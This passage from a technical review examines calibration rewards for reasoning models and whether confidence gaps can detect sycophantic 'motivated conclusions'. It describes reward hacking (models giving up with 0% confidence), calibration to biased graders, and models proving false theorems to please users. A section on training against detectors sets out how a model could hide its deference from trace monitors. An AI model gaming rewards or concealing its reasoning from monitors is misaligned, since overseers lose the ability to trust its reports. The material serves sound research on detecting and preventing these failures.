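and $f \ge g$ as $c$ approaches 0.

The equation makes the slope of the expected reward, $pf'(c) + (1-p)g'(c)$, zero at $c = p$. The inequality means that higher confidence never lowers the reward for a correct answer or raises it for a wrong one. Together with the condition at zero, it ensures that a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at every confidence level. The slope of an honest model's expected reward in $p$ is $f(p) - g(p)$, which is therefore never negative, so the reward can't fall as the model's answers become more likely to be correct.

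| Reward | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Expected reward for an honest report | Excludes hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only (RLVR) | $1$ | $0$ | $p$ | Yes |
| RLCR | $1-(1-c)^2$ | $-c^2$ | $p^2$ | Yes |
| Brier penalty alone | $-(1-c)^2$ | $-c^2$ | $-p(1-p)$ | No |
| Correctness with a doubled Brier penalty | $1-2(1-c)^2$ | $-2c^2$ | $2p^2-p$ | No |

The correctness-only reward meets the conditions only weakly, because many other reports earn as much as the honest one. When the inequality is strict, as in RLCR, the honest report earns more than any other. If the Brier penalty is doubled, a deliberately wrong answer stated with 0% confidence earns more than any honest answer with less than a 50% chance of being right. An honest answer with a 40% chance would earn −0.08 on average, while the deliberately wrong answer would earn 0.

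Rewards that meet the conditions can be interpreted as follows. Suppose someone will use the model's answer only if its stated confidence is above a threshold $t$ that the model doesn't know. An unused answer scores 0, a correct one scores 1, and a wrong one scores $-t/(1-t)$. With this penalty, using an answer has a positive expected score only if its chance of being right exceeds $t$. The model's best policy is therefore to state its true probability of being right, so that its answer is used exactly when the expected score is positive. Tan and colleagues show that averaging this score over thresholds always gives a reward that excludes hacking. RLCR is the case in which low thresholds are more common than high ones, with density $2(1-t)$.

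To test the theory, researchers trained Qwen2.5 3B, a small open model, with different rewards. The table shows its accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed, which makes a question harder if those paragraphs were relevant.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Doubled Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
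| Brier penalty alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its correct answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, as expected if it gave up where it was least likely to succeed. Models that gave up wrote responses such as "Unknown" with 0% confidence. A user might prefer such a response to a confident error, but the model also gave up on questions it could have answered.

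Models don't always learn the exploit. On the hardest problems in one mathematics set, accuracy was 31.9% with the doubled penalty and 32.3% with the correctness-only reward, although the model's success rate on most of these problems was well below the 50% threshold. Excluding the exploit doesn't guarantee good accuracy. On the easy problems of another mathematics set, one reward that meets the conditions gave 33.1% accuracy, compared with 53.1% for the correctness-only reward. The reward that gave 33.1% was an exception, since Tan and colleagues describe the accuracies of such rewards as largely similar to correctness-only training. It penalizes overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence, which may have made training harder.

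These differences in penalties also affected calibration, even among rewards that are maximized by the same stated confidence. Models trained with rewards that penalized overconfidence lightly tended to end up more overconfident than those trained with stricter penalties. The correctness-only reward, which doesn't penalize miscalibration, usually produced the most overconfident models.

### Whether calibration training costs accuracy

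The proof for RLCR shows that accuracy and calibration don't conflict in the best possible model, but they might still do so during training. Ma and colleagues argue that they do. In their experiments with Qwen3-8B, RLCR averaged 56.5% accuracy on five mathematics sets, against 60.4% for RLVR. Part of this difference comes from the prompt, since the RLVR model scored 57.4% when it also had to state its confidence. The largest loss was on the 2024 AIME competition problems, where RLCR scored 32.8% and RLVR 40.0% with the same kind of prompt. That set has only 30 problems, so the difference is about two problems.

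Their theoretical explanation is that, in an overconfident model, any change that raises accuracy works against calibration. They assume that the model's more confident responses are more often correct, so making those responses more frequent raises accuracy but also raises confidence that is already too high.

The proof leaves out part of the effect because it treats accuracy as fixed. Overconfidence falls if accuracy rises while confidence stays the same, and RLCR's reward includes this effect. An answer at 90% confidence has a Brier penalty of 0.01 if it is correct and 0.81 if it is wrong, so the calibration term also favors correct answers when a model is overconfident. The term favors wrong answers only when confidence is below 50%, and there the one-point reward for correctness outweighs it.

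The experiments make a stronger case for separating the two goals. Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO, rewards the reasoning and answer only for correctness, and the confidence number only for calibration. It averaged 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.128, compared with an ECE of 0.139 for RLCR. When they removed the separation, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258. A shared reward might hurt because a confidence number that happens to score poorly lowers the reward for good reasoning, even though the two goals agree on average.

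DCPO's confidence reward isn't a proper scoring rule, however. The model answers each question several times, and the target for each confidence number is halfway between the share of correct answers and the score for that answer (100% if correct, 0% if wrong). The penalty is the distance from this target. Suppose the model gets a question right 70% of the time and can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The target is 85% after a correct answer and 35% after a wrong one. If the model states 85%, its average distance from the target is 15 points, and if it states the true 70%, the average is 21 points. The model therefore earns the most reward by stating a number that is 15 points too high. When it is usually wrong, it earns the most by stating a number that is too low.

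### Calibration to a biased grader

Even a proper scoring rule can only calibrate confidence to the verdicts it receives. Damani and colleagues' proof holds for any yes-or-no signal, and the $z$ in the formula need not be the truth. If a grader accepts an answer with probability $a$, the expected reward is

$$E[R] = a^2 - (c-a)^2,$$

and the best report is $a$, the chance that the grader will accept the answer.

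Suppose a question has two answers, and the grader is biased towards one of them. The favored answer is true 40% of the time, but the grader accepts it 80% of the time. The other is true 60% of the time, and the grader accepts it 50% of the time.

| | Favored answer | Other answer |
|---|---|---|
| True | 40% | 60% |
| Accepted by the grader | 80% | 50% |
| Best stated confidence | 80% | 50% |
| Expected reward for that report | 0.64 | 0.25 |

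The model maximizes its expected reward by giving the favored answer at 80% confidence, 40 percentage points above that answer's true accuracy. If it stated the true 40% instead, its expected reward would fall from 0.64 to 0.48. The reward also leads the model to choose an answer that is wrong 60% of the time, even though the other answer is more likely to be true. With an accurate grader, the maximum expected reward would be 0.16 for the favored answer and 0.36 for the other.

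This model is perfectly calibrated against the grader's verdicts, with an ECE of zero, so a developer who trains and tests with the same grader would see no problem. Only an independent check of the answers would reveal the 40-point gap.

The model's numbers match those of Models D and E, which stated 80% confidence in suggestions that were right 40% of the time. The model may come to overestimate the favored answer, like Model D, or it may keep an accurate internal estimate but report the chance of acceptance instead, like Model E. Both earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't determine which of the two the model resembles.

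Bias towards particular answers does more harm than random grading errors. If a grader reverses 10% of its verdicts at random, the best confidence to report is 82% for an answer that is 90% likely to be true and 42% for one that is 40% likely. Both move towards 50%, but the likelier answer still gets the higher confidence, whereas the biased grading in the table reverses that order.

Real graders also make systematic errors. Damani and colleagues graded HotpotQA by exact match, which can reject a correct answer because of its wording. Such errors would push stated confidence too low. For mathematics, they kept only problems with numerical answers, because these are easier to check reliably. Tan and colleagues warn that grading errors may affect the confidence a model learns to state. The risk is greatest when answers can't be checked automatically and the grader is a person or another model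 that may favor certain conclusions or agreement with the user.

A developer could correct for a known bias by using a sample of answers checked with a more reliable method. If the grader in the example accepts the favored answer whenever it is true, it must also accept it in two thirds of the cases where it is false, since $0.4 + 0.6 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 0.8$. The developer could use these two rates to convert an 80% chance of acceptance back to a 40% chance of being true. But the conversion would fail if the grader's bias varied by type of question.

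### Why training sees few confidence values

During reinforcement learning, a model learns only from the responses it produces, even with a good reward and an accurate grader. If it never states 40% confidence, it can't learn from the reward that 40% would have been better.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, measured the confidence three open models state before training with calibration rewards. Fewer than 5% of responses had confidence below 50%, and most stated one of a few high values, whether the answer was correct or incorrect. When they trained Qwen3-8B with one such method, RLCR, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise. The trained model still used few values for each question. It was 39.1% less accurate on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7%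 lower.

They explain this with the formula for how strongly training changes a value's probability. If the model states value $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, and that value earns an expected reward of $u_i$ when the average is $J$, the push on its score is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J).$$

Suppose an answer is 40% likely to be correct, and the model states 95% confidence in 98% of its attempts and 40% confidence in the other 2%. Stating 40% would reduce the expected Brier penalty from about 0.54 to 0.24, but because the model rarely states it, training's push towards it is only 0.006. If the model stated each value half the time, the push would be 0.076, nearly 13 times as strong. With eight attempts per question, there is about an 85% chance that none of them states 40%.

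Their remedy, CalibSFT, adds a stage of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each answer gets a confidence label halfway between the share of correct answers and its own score, which is 100% if correct and 0% if wrong. If the model gets 30 of the 50 right, the correct answers are labeled 80% and the wrong ones 30%, so the labels average 60%, the model's accuracy on that question. The researchers select examples so that every label is equally common, and train the model to state these labels. The model learns to imitate the reasoning only from correct answers. Across 16 question sets and five methods of reinforcement learning, starting from this model improved calibration and discrimination while keeping accuracy comparable.

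RLCR can sometimes improve discrimination without such help. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, AUROC on HotpotQA rose from 0.54 to 0.69. When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its average AUROC rose from 0.609 to 0.753. They had turned off the model's thinking mode, which may have affected how widely its confidence varied at the start.

### Replacing the stated number

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, argue that better rewards can't solve the problem as long as the model writes its confidence as text. A written number is partly random, and a Brier reward penalizes the randomness. If an answer is 70% likely to be correct and the model states 60% half the time and 80% the other half, its expected penalty is 0.01 larger than if it always stated 70%. The reward therefore pushes the model towards one number for each answer. In practice, different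 answers also came to share the same number, though the reward doesn't require this. Models trained with RLVR, RLCR and DCPO all used the equivalent of fewer than ten equally common values.

The second drawback is that a written number gives training little information. The reward scores only the number the model wrote, so training has to try other numbers to determine whether a slightly higher or lower one would have earned more.

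Their method, CREDO, reserves two special tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, and reads the probability the model gives to each at a fixed point after its answer. The confidence is

$$c = \frac{\Pr(\text{high})}{\Pr(\text{high}) + \Pr(\text{low})}.$$

If the model gives the high token a probability of 0.6 and the low token 0.2, the confidence is 75%. This value can vary continuously and is not random once the response is written. Training can also calculate exactly how a small change in the model would affect the error, and use that to adjust the model directly. Fan and colleagues report that CREDO had the best accuracy and calibration of the methods they compared in mathematics and programming.

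They train the readout towards the same kind of mixed target as DCPO, but penalize the squared distance from it. For the question that the model gets right 70% of the time, the best readout is then the average of the 85% target for right answers and the 35% target for wrong ones, weighted by how often each occurs, which is the true 70%. But with equal weights in the mixed target, even a model that could tell its right and wrong answers apart perfectly would learn to give them 85% and 35%. The mixed target makes training steadier but loses some discrimination.

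With CREDO, researchers measure confidence from a readout instead of from what the model states, and a user sees it only if the developer displays it. The model's wording could still be more certain than the readout, and nothing in the readout's training would make the two match. The readout is also trained on the grader's verdicts, so in the example of the biased grader it would settle at 80% as well.

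## When a change in calibration would be evidence of a motivated conclusion

Sahoo tested a reward for agreement because of a hypothesis about detection: if sycophancy really changes what a model treats as probable, it should leave a measurable mark on the model's confidence. An auditor could then look for motivated conclusions by looking for answers whose confidence exceeds their accuracy, even if the traces read like honest arguments. This inference needs four premises:

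1. Motivated conclusions are less accurate than independent agreement.
2. Stated confidence doesn't fall far enough to match.
3. Neither difficult questions nor legitimate updating explains the resulting gap.
4. An auditor can measure the gap where it matters.

### Whether motivated conclusions are less accurate

Some experiments guarantee the first premise by design. On questions with a correct answer, Feng and colleagues suggested only wrong options, so a model that adopted a suggestion was always wrong. Mirtaheri and Belkin hinted at each option in turn, so on four-option questions one hint in four was correct. Real users may be right far more often, and a model could gain accuracy by switching to their answers.

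The premise still holds as a comparison with independent agreement. Suppose a question has two options, the model alone is right with probability $m$, users are right with probability $u$, and their errors are independent. When the model and the user agree independently, the odds that they are right are

$$\frac{m}{1-m} \times \frac{u}{1-u}.$$

When the model would have disagreed but adopts the user's answer, the odds are

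$$\frac{1-m}{m} \times \frac{u}{1-u}.$$

If the model is right 70% of the time and users 60%, the answers they both reach independently are 78% accurate, and the answers the model adopts from users are 39% accurate. With users who are right 80% of the time, the figures are 90% and 63%. Adopted answers are less accurate than independently shared ones whenever the model alone does better than chance, however accurate the users are.

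But the same is true of a model that openly defers to the user. The lower accuracy comes from the conflict between the user's view and the model's own judgment, whether or not the trace conceals that conflict. Lower accuracy also doesn't show that switching was a mistake. If users are right 80% of the time, adopting their answers raises accuracy on the disputed questions from 37% to 63%.

### Whether confidence stays high

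No experiment has tested the second premise directly in a reasoning model, so the support for it is indirect. Hiremath and Hiremath warn that a stated number may reflect the fluency of the preceding reasoning. If so, a fluent argument for the favored answer would produce as much confidence as an honest one. Feng and colleagues found that traces written with and without a suggestion were similar in both meaning and style, though they didn't measure confidence. A trace might therefore give the model evaluating it little reason to lower its confidence.

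A model could nevertheless lower its confidence when it adopts an answer it would not otherwise have chosen. Calibration rewards would encourage this if the training questions included users' suggestions. If motivated conclusions were right 30% of the time and the model stated 30% confidence in them, they would show no overconfidence gap. The low confidence would still warn the user, but a calibration audit would miss them all. An auditor therefore has to test the second premise for each model instead of assuming it.

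### Difficulty, trace length and legitimate updating

Difficulty is the most serious alternative explanation for a gap. The table shows how often models that reasoned step by step adopted a user's wrong suggestion in Feng and colleagues' experiment.

| Model | Original answer correct | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.2% | 45.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.1% | 34.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.9% | 26.5% |
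| Gemma 2 9B | 14.5% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2% | 20.0% |
| o3-mini | 1.3% | 7.0% |

All six models gave in to the user more often on questions they had already got wrong. Motivated conclusions will therefore be concentrated on hard questions, where models tend to be overconfident even without pressure. An auditor who compared these conclusions with easier questions on which the model reached the user's answer independently would mistakenly attribute that existing overconfidence to user pressure.

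Comparing a model's answers to the same questions with and without pressure isolates the effect of pressure on calibration. For example, suppose motivated conclusions have 80% mean confidence and 30% accuracy, a gap of 50 points. If the model answers the same questions without pressure at 75% mean confidence and 45% accuracy, the gap is 30 points, so pressure added 20 points.

Pressure may also change how much the model writes. If longer reasoning inflates confidence, the change in length alone could widen the gap. An auditor can check for this by recording trace lengths and repeating the test with the same reasoning budget in both conditions.

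Legitimate updating is harder to rule out. Even a model that follows Bayes' rule can look miscalibrated if an experimenter plants only wrong suggestions. A gap between its confidence and its accuracy is therefore evidence that it updated too much only if the suggestions were right about as often as the model had reason to expect.

A model that updates too much on a user's opinion hasn't necessarily reached a motivated conclusion, because it might overrate everyone's opinion and openly cite it. A model could also reach a motivated conclusion without being miscalibrated, if it gave the user's opinion exactly the right weight and switched its answer for that reason, but wrote an argument that never mentioned the user.

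### Measuring the gap where it matters

An auditor needs the correct answers to calculate the gap, but anyone who has them can simply mark the model's work. To audit questions without known answers, the auditor can measure the gap on similar questions that have them and apply the result. This works only if the model responds to pressure in much the same way on both sets. Mirtaheri and Belkin's models resisted hints most often on algebra problems and switched to the hinted answer considerably more often on common-sense questions, so an audit that used only algebra could miss much of the problem.

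The effect may also be too small to detect, and Sahoo's experiment detected no effect. Suppose pressure turns 5% of a model's answers from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, so accuracy falls by 3 points. If the auditor asks each question once with pressure and once without, the standard error of that change is 1.9 points with 200 questions and 0.8 points with 1,000, so only the larger test would reliably detect the drop.

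### A gap in a set does not identify an answer

Even a large, well-measured calibration gap describes a set of answers, and that set can include answers the model reached independently. For example, if 200 of a model's answers match what users favored, the model might have reached half of them independently.

| Answers | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 independent | 80% | 85% | 5 points |
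| 100 motivated | 30% | 80% | 50 points |
| All 200 | 55% | 82.5% | 27.5 points |

A gap of 27.5 points would justify an investigation. The confidence of a single answer adds little. Suppose, for example, that the model uses only three confidence values.

| Stated confidence | Independent answers | Motivated answers | Share motivated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 45 | 35 | 44% |
| 80% | 35 | 30 | 46% |
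| 60% | 20 | 35 | 64% |

Before looking at the stated confidence, an auditor would give each answer a 50% chance of being motivated. A stated confidence of 100% lowers that chance only to 44%, and a stated confidence of 60% raises it to 64%. Low confidence distinguishes motivated answers from independent ones with an AUROC of only 0.58. Flagging every answer stated at 60% would catch 35 motivated answers, miss 65, and wrongly flag 20 independent ones.

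Correctness is more informative to the auditor. Of the 90 wrong answers, 70 are motivated (78%), compared with 30 of the 110 correct ones (27%). The motivated group is 50 points less accurate than the independent group but only 5 points less confident, so accuracy accounts for nearly all of the difference between the groups. The confidence figures also show that the model gave users almost no warning of the lower accuracy.

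The gap between confidence and accuracy also doesn't show, by itself, how many answers are motivated. If the auditor already knew that the gap was 5 points for unmotivated answers and 50 for motivated ones, an overall gap of 27.5 points would imply that half the answers were motivated. But a model with no motivated conclusions would have the same gap if it answered a hard set of questions with 82.5% confidence and got 55% right.

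### Hard cases

A gap can also have other causes, and motivated conclusions don't always widen it. The table gives invented averages for five sets of questions, without and with pressure. In each of the first four sets, the user's view changes many of the model's answers.

| Case | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap in points | Motivated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The favored answers are mostly true | 50% → 80% | 80% → 85% | 30 → 5 | Yes |
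| The model can't solve the questions | 25% → 25% | 60% → 60% | 35 → 35 | Yes |
| The model is unsure and says so | 50% → 50% | 50% → 50% | 0 → 0 | Depends on the trace |
| The trace openly defers to the user | 70% → 40% | 75% → 80% | 5 → 40 | No |
| Pressure lowers confidence in correct answers | 90% → 90% | 95% → 75% | 5 → −15 | No |

When the favored answers are mostly true, pressure improves calibration, so an auditor who looks only for a growing gap between confidence and accuracy will conclude that nothing is wrong. The auditor can find the answers that changed only by comparing them with the answers the model gave without pressure. Mirtaheri and Belkin note that models may process correct hints differently from misleading ones, so a detector built on wrong suggestions might miss these cases.

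On questions the model can't solve, it replaces its own guess with the user's. If there are four options and the user's suggestions are right no more often than chance, accuracy doesn't change. The trace still misleads the reader by presenting the user's guess as something the model worked out.

A model that is unsure between two answers may reasonably let the user's opinion break the tie. If the model admits this in its trace, the answer isn't a motivated conclusion. If it instead argues for the user's option and ends at 50% confidence, the answer is motivated, even though the stated confidence matches the model's uncertainty. Uncertainty alone is therefore not evidence of motivation. The coding rules in *Talked Out of the Truth* likewise exclude traces that reach the correct conclusion and then merely hedge.

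A model can produce a large gap by openly deferring to the user. *MONICA* (2025), a study of sycophancy within traces, gives the example "The user says C, so I will go with C." It notes that such passages are often only a few sentences in a longer trace, so a reader could miss them. *Talked Out of the Truth* uses one label for traces in which the model treats the user's belief as a reason to reconsider, and another for traces in which it acknowledges the correct answer and then reinterprets the image to fit the user's view. The study counts both as sycophantic reasoning, but the model argues for the favored answer on the merits only in the second kind. An auditor also needs to distinguish the two kinds, and can't do so from confidence numbers.

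In the last case, the model keeps its correct answers but loses confidence in them. A study that reported only ECE would show a rise from at least 0.05 to at least 0.15, which a reader could mistake for inflated confidence. The sign of the gap between confidence and accuracy shows that the model has become underconfident.

### An adequate test

A test that could support the inference would put each question to the model in four ways.

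| Prompt | What it measures |
|---|---|
| The question alone | Accuracy and confidence without pressure |
| The question with an irrelevant sentence | The effect of adding any text |
| The question with a third party's opinion | The weight the model gives to opinions in general |
| The question with the same opinion from the user | The extra weight it gives to the user |

The experimenter knows the answers but keeps them from the model, and has the user favor a correct option on some questions and a wrong one on others, in a stated proportion. After each trace, the experimenter asks the model for a confidence number, using the same wording each time.

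Every prompt needs repeated runs. Feng and colleagues, and Mirtaheri and Belkin, used greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most likely next token. This removes random variation but can exaggerate small effects. If one answer is only slightly more likely than another, a trivial change in the prompt may reverse their order, and the greedy output will switch completely. Twenty sampled runs of each prompt would show whether the answer's frequency changed a little or a lot.

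The experimenter can also use the runs without pressure to match questions by difficulty, but should sort the questions by success rate in half of these runs and take the baseline from the other half. Otherwise some questions would look hard only because the model was unlucky, and the same bad luck would distort the baseline.

The third party must be about as credible as the user. In Feng and colleagues' step-by-step condition, o3-mini abandoned 1.3% of its correct answers when the user suggested a different one and 11.6% when a Stanford professor did. Llama 3.1 showed the opposite pattern, abandoning 25.1% for the user and 18.4% for the professor. An expert is therefore a poor substitute for an ordinary user, and it would be better to give both people the same stated record, such as being right on 60% of similar questions. Atwell and colleagues also warn that a prompt mentioning only one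 outside opinion may suggest that the user shares it. If so, subtracting the third party's effect will understate the user's.

If the pressure lasts several turns, the control conversation needs neutral turns as well, like those Harshavardhan used.

With these data, an experimenter can estimate the calibration of motivated conclusions as a group without identifying any of them. In the example of 200 answers, suppose the repeated runs show that half of the favored answers would not have appeared without pressure, and that the favored answers the model gives unprompted are 80% accurate at 85% confidence. The other half must then have

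$$\text{accuracy} = 2 \times 55\% - 80\% = 30\%, \qquad \text{mean confidence} = 2 \times 82.5\% - 85\% = 80\%.$$

This assumes that pressure doesn't affect confidence in the independent answers, which is doubtful because a user's agreement should raise it. If confidence in those answers had risen to 90%, the motivated group's mean confidence would be 75%. The experimenter would also have to read or classify the traces to separate motivated conclusions from open deference.

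Any threshold or formula for detecting motivated conclusions should be fitted on one set of questions and tested on another, preferably in different subjects. Otherwise it may be detecting which topics are hard for the model.

### What is possible without known answers

When nobody knows the correct answer, an auditor can still compare the model's confidence in the same answer when a user favors it and when a user opposes it. Suppose a question has two answers, A and B, and the model gives A an 80% probability when the user favors A and 35% when the user favors B. The difference in log-odds is

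$$\ln\frac{0.80}{0.20} - \ln\frac{0.35}{0.65} \approx 2.0.$$

If the two shifts are equal, a user's opinion therefore shifts the model by about 1.0 in each direction. Under Bayes' rule, a shift of that size would be right if users were independent and correct 73% of the time. The auditor can ask whether users are that reliable on such questions, which may be easier to judge than the answer.

Opposite answers also put a minimum on overconfidence. If the model tells one user A at 80% confidence and another user B at 80%, at most one answer is right. Accuracy over the pair is at most 50%, so the gap is at least 30 points, whichever answer is true. For confidences $c_1$ and $c_2$ in two incompatible answers, the minimum is

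$$\frac{c_1 + c_2 - 1}{2}.$$

This figure applies to a test in which each side has equal support. If users favored the true answer 80% of the time in ordinary use, a model that adopted their answers with 80% confidence would be well calibrated there.

*THESIS-MoE* makes a similar comparison with answer scores instead of stated confidence. For each question, it subtracts the model's score for the other option from its score for the option the user favors, then subtracts the same difference measured with no opinion in the prompt. Zero means the opinion had no effect, and a negative result means the model moved away from the user's opinion. The user favors each label, such as A or B, equally often, so a preference for one label isn't mistaken for agreement with the user.

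Auditors also have to be careful how they ask a model for its confidence. Instead of running a model repeatedly, Atwell and colleagues tried asking it to predict how many times out of ten it would call an outcome true. For GPT-4o mini, with no opinion in the prompt, the distance from the Bayesian benchmark was 0.420 with this question and 0.197 when they asked directly for a probability. A model's forecast of its own repeated answers is therefore a poor substitute for repeated runs.

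These comparisons show how much a user's view affects the model, but not whether the favored answer was true or how much accuracy the model lost.

### Training against the detector

A detector that works on today's model may fail after developers use it in training. Suppose they subtract reward whenever it flags an answer. The model can avoid the penalty by no longer adopting favored answers for bad reasons, or it can keep adopting them and change whatever the detector measures. Both changes avoid the penalty, so training will tend to produce whichever is easier.

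In the example of 200 answers, a detector that flagged low confidence would teach the model to state 100% for motivated conclusions. A model could also avoid a penalty on differences between prompts by giving every option equal probability in every prompt, since the user's opinion would then have no effect. *THESIS-MoE* trains small added components to reduce the effect of opinions and guards against this by also penalizing changes in the model's scores when the prompt contains no opinion.

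The overconfidence gap on questions with known answers is harder to game. Training with a proper scoring rule and accurate grading should shrink it, which helps users even if some answers are still motivated. But developers can then no longer use the gap to detect those answers. The model might also become calibrated only on the kinds of question developers can grade, and remain overconfident on the others.

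If a grader penalizes reasoning traces that mention the user's preference, the model may also learn to omit the preference and still follow it, turning open deference into motivated conclusions. OpenAI addressed this risk in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, guidelines published in September 2026. According to The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines call for hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders during reinforcement learning, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring of it.

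OpenAI had not always kept to this. Graders read traces during some of the training of its recent models, according to *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* by Redwood Research, an outside group. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, or how well a monitor can predict a model's behavior, including misbehavior. It couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it expects that enough pressure on traces would eventually reduce monitorability. Redwood mostly agreed with the analysis. *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, also from OpenAI, reports that ordinary reinforcement learning didn't appear to meaningfully harm monitorability at the scales then in use.

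Hiding the trace from graders doesn't protect stated confidence in the same way, because the confidence a user sees is usually part of the final answer, which the grader still reads. If the grader prefers answers that sound sure, training can still inflate stated confidence. An auditor who relies on calibration would therefore also need to keep the audit questions and their results out of the reward, and replace the questions from time to time. Developers who repeatedly choose between versions of a model by their audit scores apply a weaker form of the same pressure.

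## What experiments on detecting motivated conclusions have found

If stated confidence can help detect motivated conclusions, models should state different confidence when they accept a user's false claim than when they reject it. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) tested this by asking models to prove false theorems. Other researchers have trained probes to find signs of motivated conclusions in a model's activations.

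### Proofs of false theorems

Petrov and colleagues started with more than 600 problems from mathematics competitions held in 2025. GPT-5-mini used each problem's solution to turn it into a false but plausible claim, and a medalist from the International Mathematical Olympiad improved or discarded the results. This left 504 false theorems. In one original problem, the task is to find the difference between the largest and smallest possible areas of a hexagon with given corners. In the altered version, the task is to prove that the difference is 40, which is false. The only user pressure is the false premise in the request.

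GPT-5-mini also judged the responses. It saw the original problem and its solution, and put each response into one of four categories:

- Ideal: the model disproves the false statement and recovers the original theorem.
- Corrected: the model recovers the original theorem without disproving the false statement.
- Detected: the model recognizes that the statement is false but doesn't recover the original theorem.
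- Sycophantic: the model misses the flaw and offers a proof of the false statement.

Each response's final label was the majority verdict of three such judgments, which agreed with human labels on 95% of 250 responses. Among ten models, each tested with the largest reasoning budget it allowed, GPT-5 had the lowest rate of sycophantic proofs, at 29.0%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest, at 70.2%.

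Some of these false proofs are probably ordinary mistakes, in which the model didn't notice that the theorem was false. Among problems that asked for a proof, GPT-5's rate of false proofs was 21.5% where it could solve the original problem and 47.7% where it couldn't. But DeepSeek-V3.1 could often have avoided the false proof, since its rate fell by 34.1 percentage points when the prompt told it to check whether the statement was provable.

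The models may also have accepted the premise regardless of who proposed it, rather than deferring to the user. In another test, the researchers edited the conversation so that the model itself seemed to have proposed the false theorem, and the rate of sycophantic proofs rose by up to 15.6 points. The researchers could have run a paired test by asking each model whether the statement was true, without requesting a proof, and comparing the answers.

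### Stated confidence as a warning sign

For the confidence test, Petrov and colleagues told five models to end each solution with a number from 0 to 100 for their confidence in it, and collected one solution per problem from each model. The sycophancy rates below come from the main test, whose prompt didn't include this instruction.

| Model | Sycophancy rate | Responses with higher stated confidence |
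|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 65.1% | Sycophantic |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.6% | Sycophantic |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70.2% | Not sycophantic |
| o4-mini | 46.6% | Not sycophantic |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 33.7% | Almost no difference |

Confidence was at best a moderate signal of sycophancy. The highest AUROC among the two Qwen models and DeepSeek-V3.1 was 0.75, while GPT-OSS-120B's was about 0.5, which is chance level. For o4-mini, the pattern was too irregular for a single threshold to capture fully. If the confidence numbers for sycophantic and other responses followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.75 would mean that a threshold catching 80% of the sycophantic proofs also flagged about 46% of the other responses.

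An auditor would also need labeled examples from each model to know whether high or low confidence is the warning sign. If flagging high confidence gives an AUROC of 0.75 on one model, it would give 0.25, which is worse than chance, on a model where the pattern is equally strong but reversed.

The question about confidence may have contributed to this difference between models. A model that proves the false statement is rating a finished proof, while a model that objects that the statement is false but can't recover the original theorem is rating an incomplete answer, and may give a low number because it hasn't done what the user asked. The Qwen models could therefore have stated lower confidence in their objections even if they were sure the theorem was false. Asking every model for the probability that the theorem as given is true would be clearer.

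The experiment also can't show whether the false premise inflated confidence, because the analysis doesn't include the same models' confidence in their proofs of the original theorems.

### Choosing among sixteen responses

Petrov and colleagues then tried to use stated confidence to reduce sycophancy. They generated 16 responses to each problem with Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-4B, and selected either the most confident or the least confident one. Choosing the least confident response lowered Qwen3-235B's sycophancy rate by 6.4 points. The other selection rules had a negligible effect or raised the rate.

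The rule failed for Qwen3-4B even though that model also stated higher confidence in sycophantic proofs. This can happen because AUROC compares responses to different problems, whereas the selection rule compares responses to the same problem. Suppose a model always proves the false theorem on half the problems, with 90% confidence, and always rejects it on the other half, with 70% confidence. Confidence would perfectly separate sycophantic responses from the rest, but selecting the least confident response would change nothing, because all 16 responses to a problem would be of the same kind.

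The text of the responses was more useful than the confidence numbers. When each model compared four of its own responses in a knockout tournament, the sycophancy rate fell by 8.6 points for Qwen3-235B and 5.4 points for Qwen3-4B. The models still often chose a sycophantic proof over an honest response.

For Qwen3-4B, the researchers also measured confidence from token probabilities. One measure was entropy, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over more possible next tokens. With $P_{im}$ as the probability of the $m$-th likeliest token at position $i$ in a response of $L$ tokens, the average entropy is

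$$E = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sum_{m=1}^{20} P_{im}\log P_{im}.$$

Token entropy was higher on average in Qwen3-4B's sycophantic proofs, and two related measures also indicated lower confidence, even though the model stated more confidence in these proofs. An auditor who switched from stated confidence to a token measure would therefore have to treat low confidence, rather than high, as the sign of sycophancy. The token measures also detected sycophancy less well, with AUROCs at least 9% lower than that of stated confidence.

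These opposite results make it risky to use token probabilities as a substitute for stated confidence in studies of pressure. Token probabilities averaged over thousands of tokens include uncertainty about wording and the next step, while stated confidence is a single judgment about the finished solution.

### A probe trained on paired runs

Mirtaheri and Belkin labeled their data with the paired test, using hints as the pressure. Suppose the model chooses A without a hint. If a hint towards B makes it choose B, the case is motivated. If it stays with A despite that hint, the case is resistant. If the hint favors A and the model chooses A, the case is aligned, their term for independent agreement.

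The experiments used Qwen3-8B with thinking switched on, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B on four sets of multiple-choice questions covering general knowledge, algebra, school science and common sense. Some hints attributed an answer to an expert, some placed the answer in an XML tag for the correct choice, and some put it in an earlier reply that seemed to come from the model. The earlier reply produced the most motivated cases, and the XML tag the fewest.

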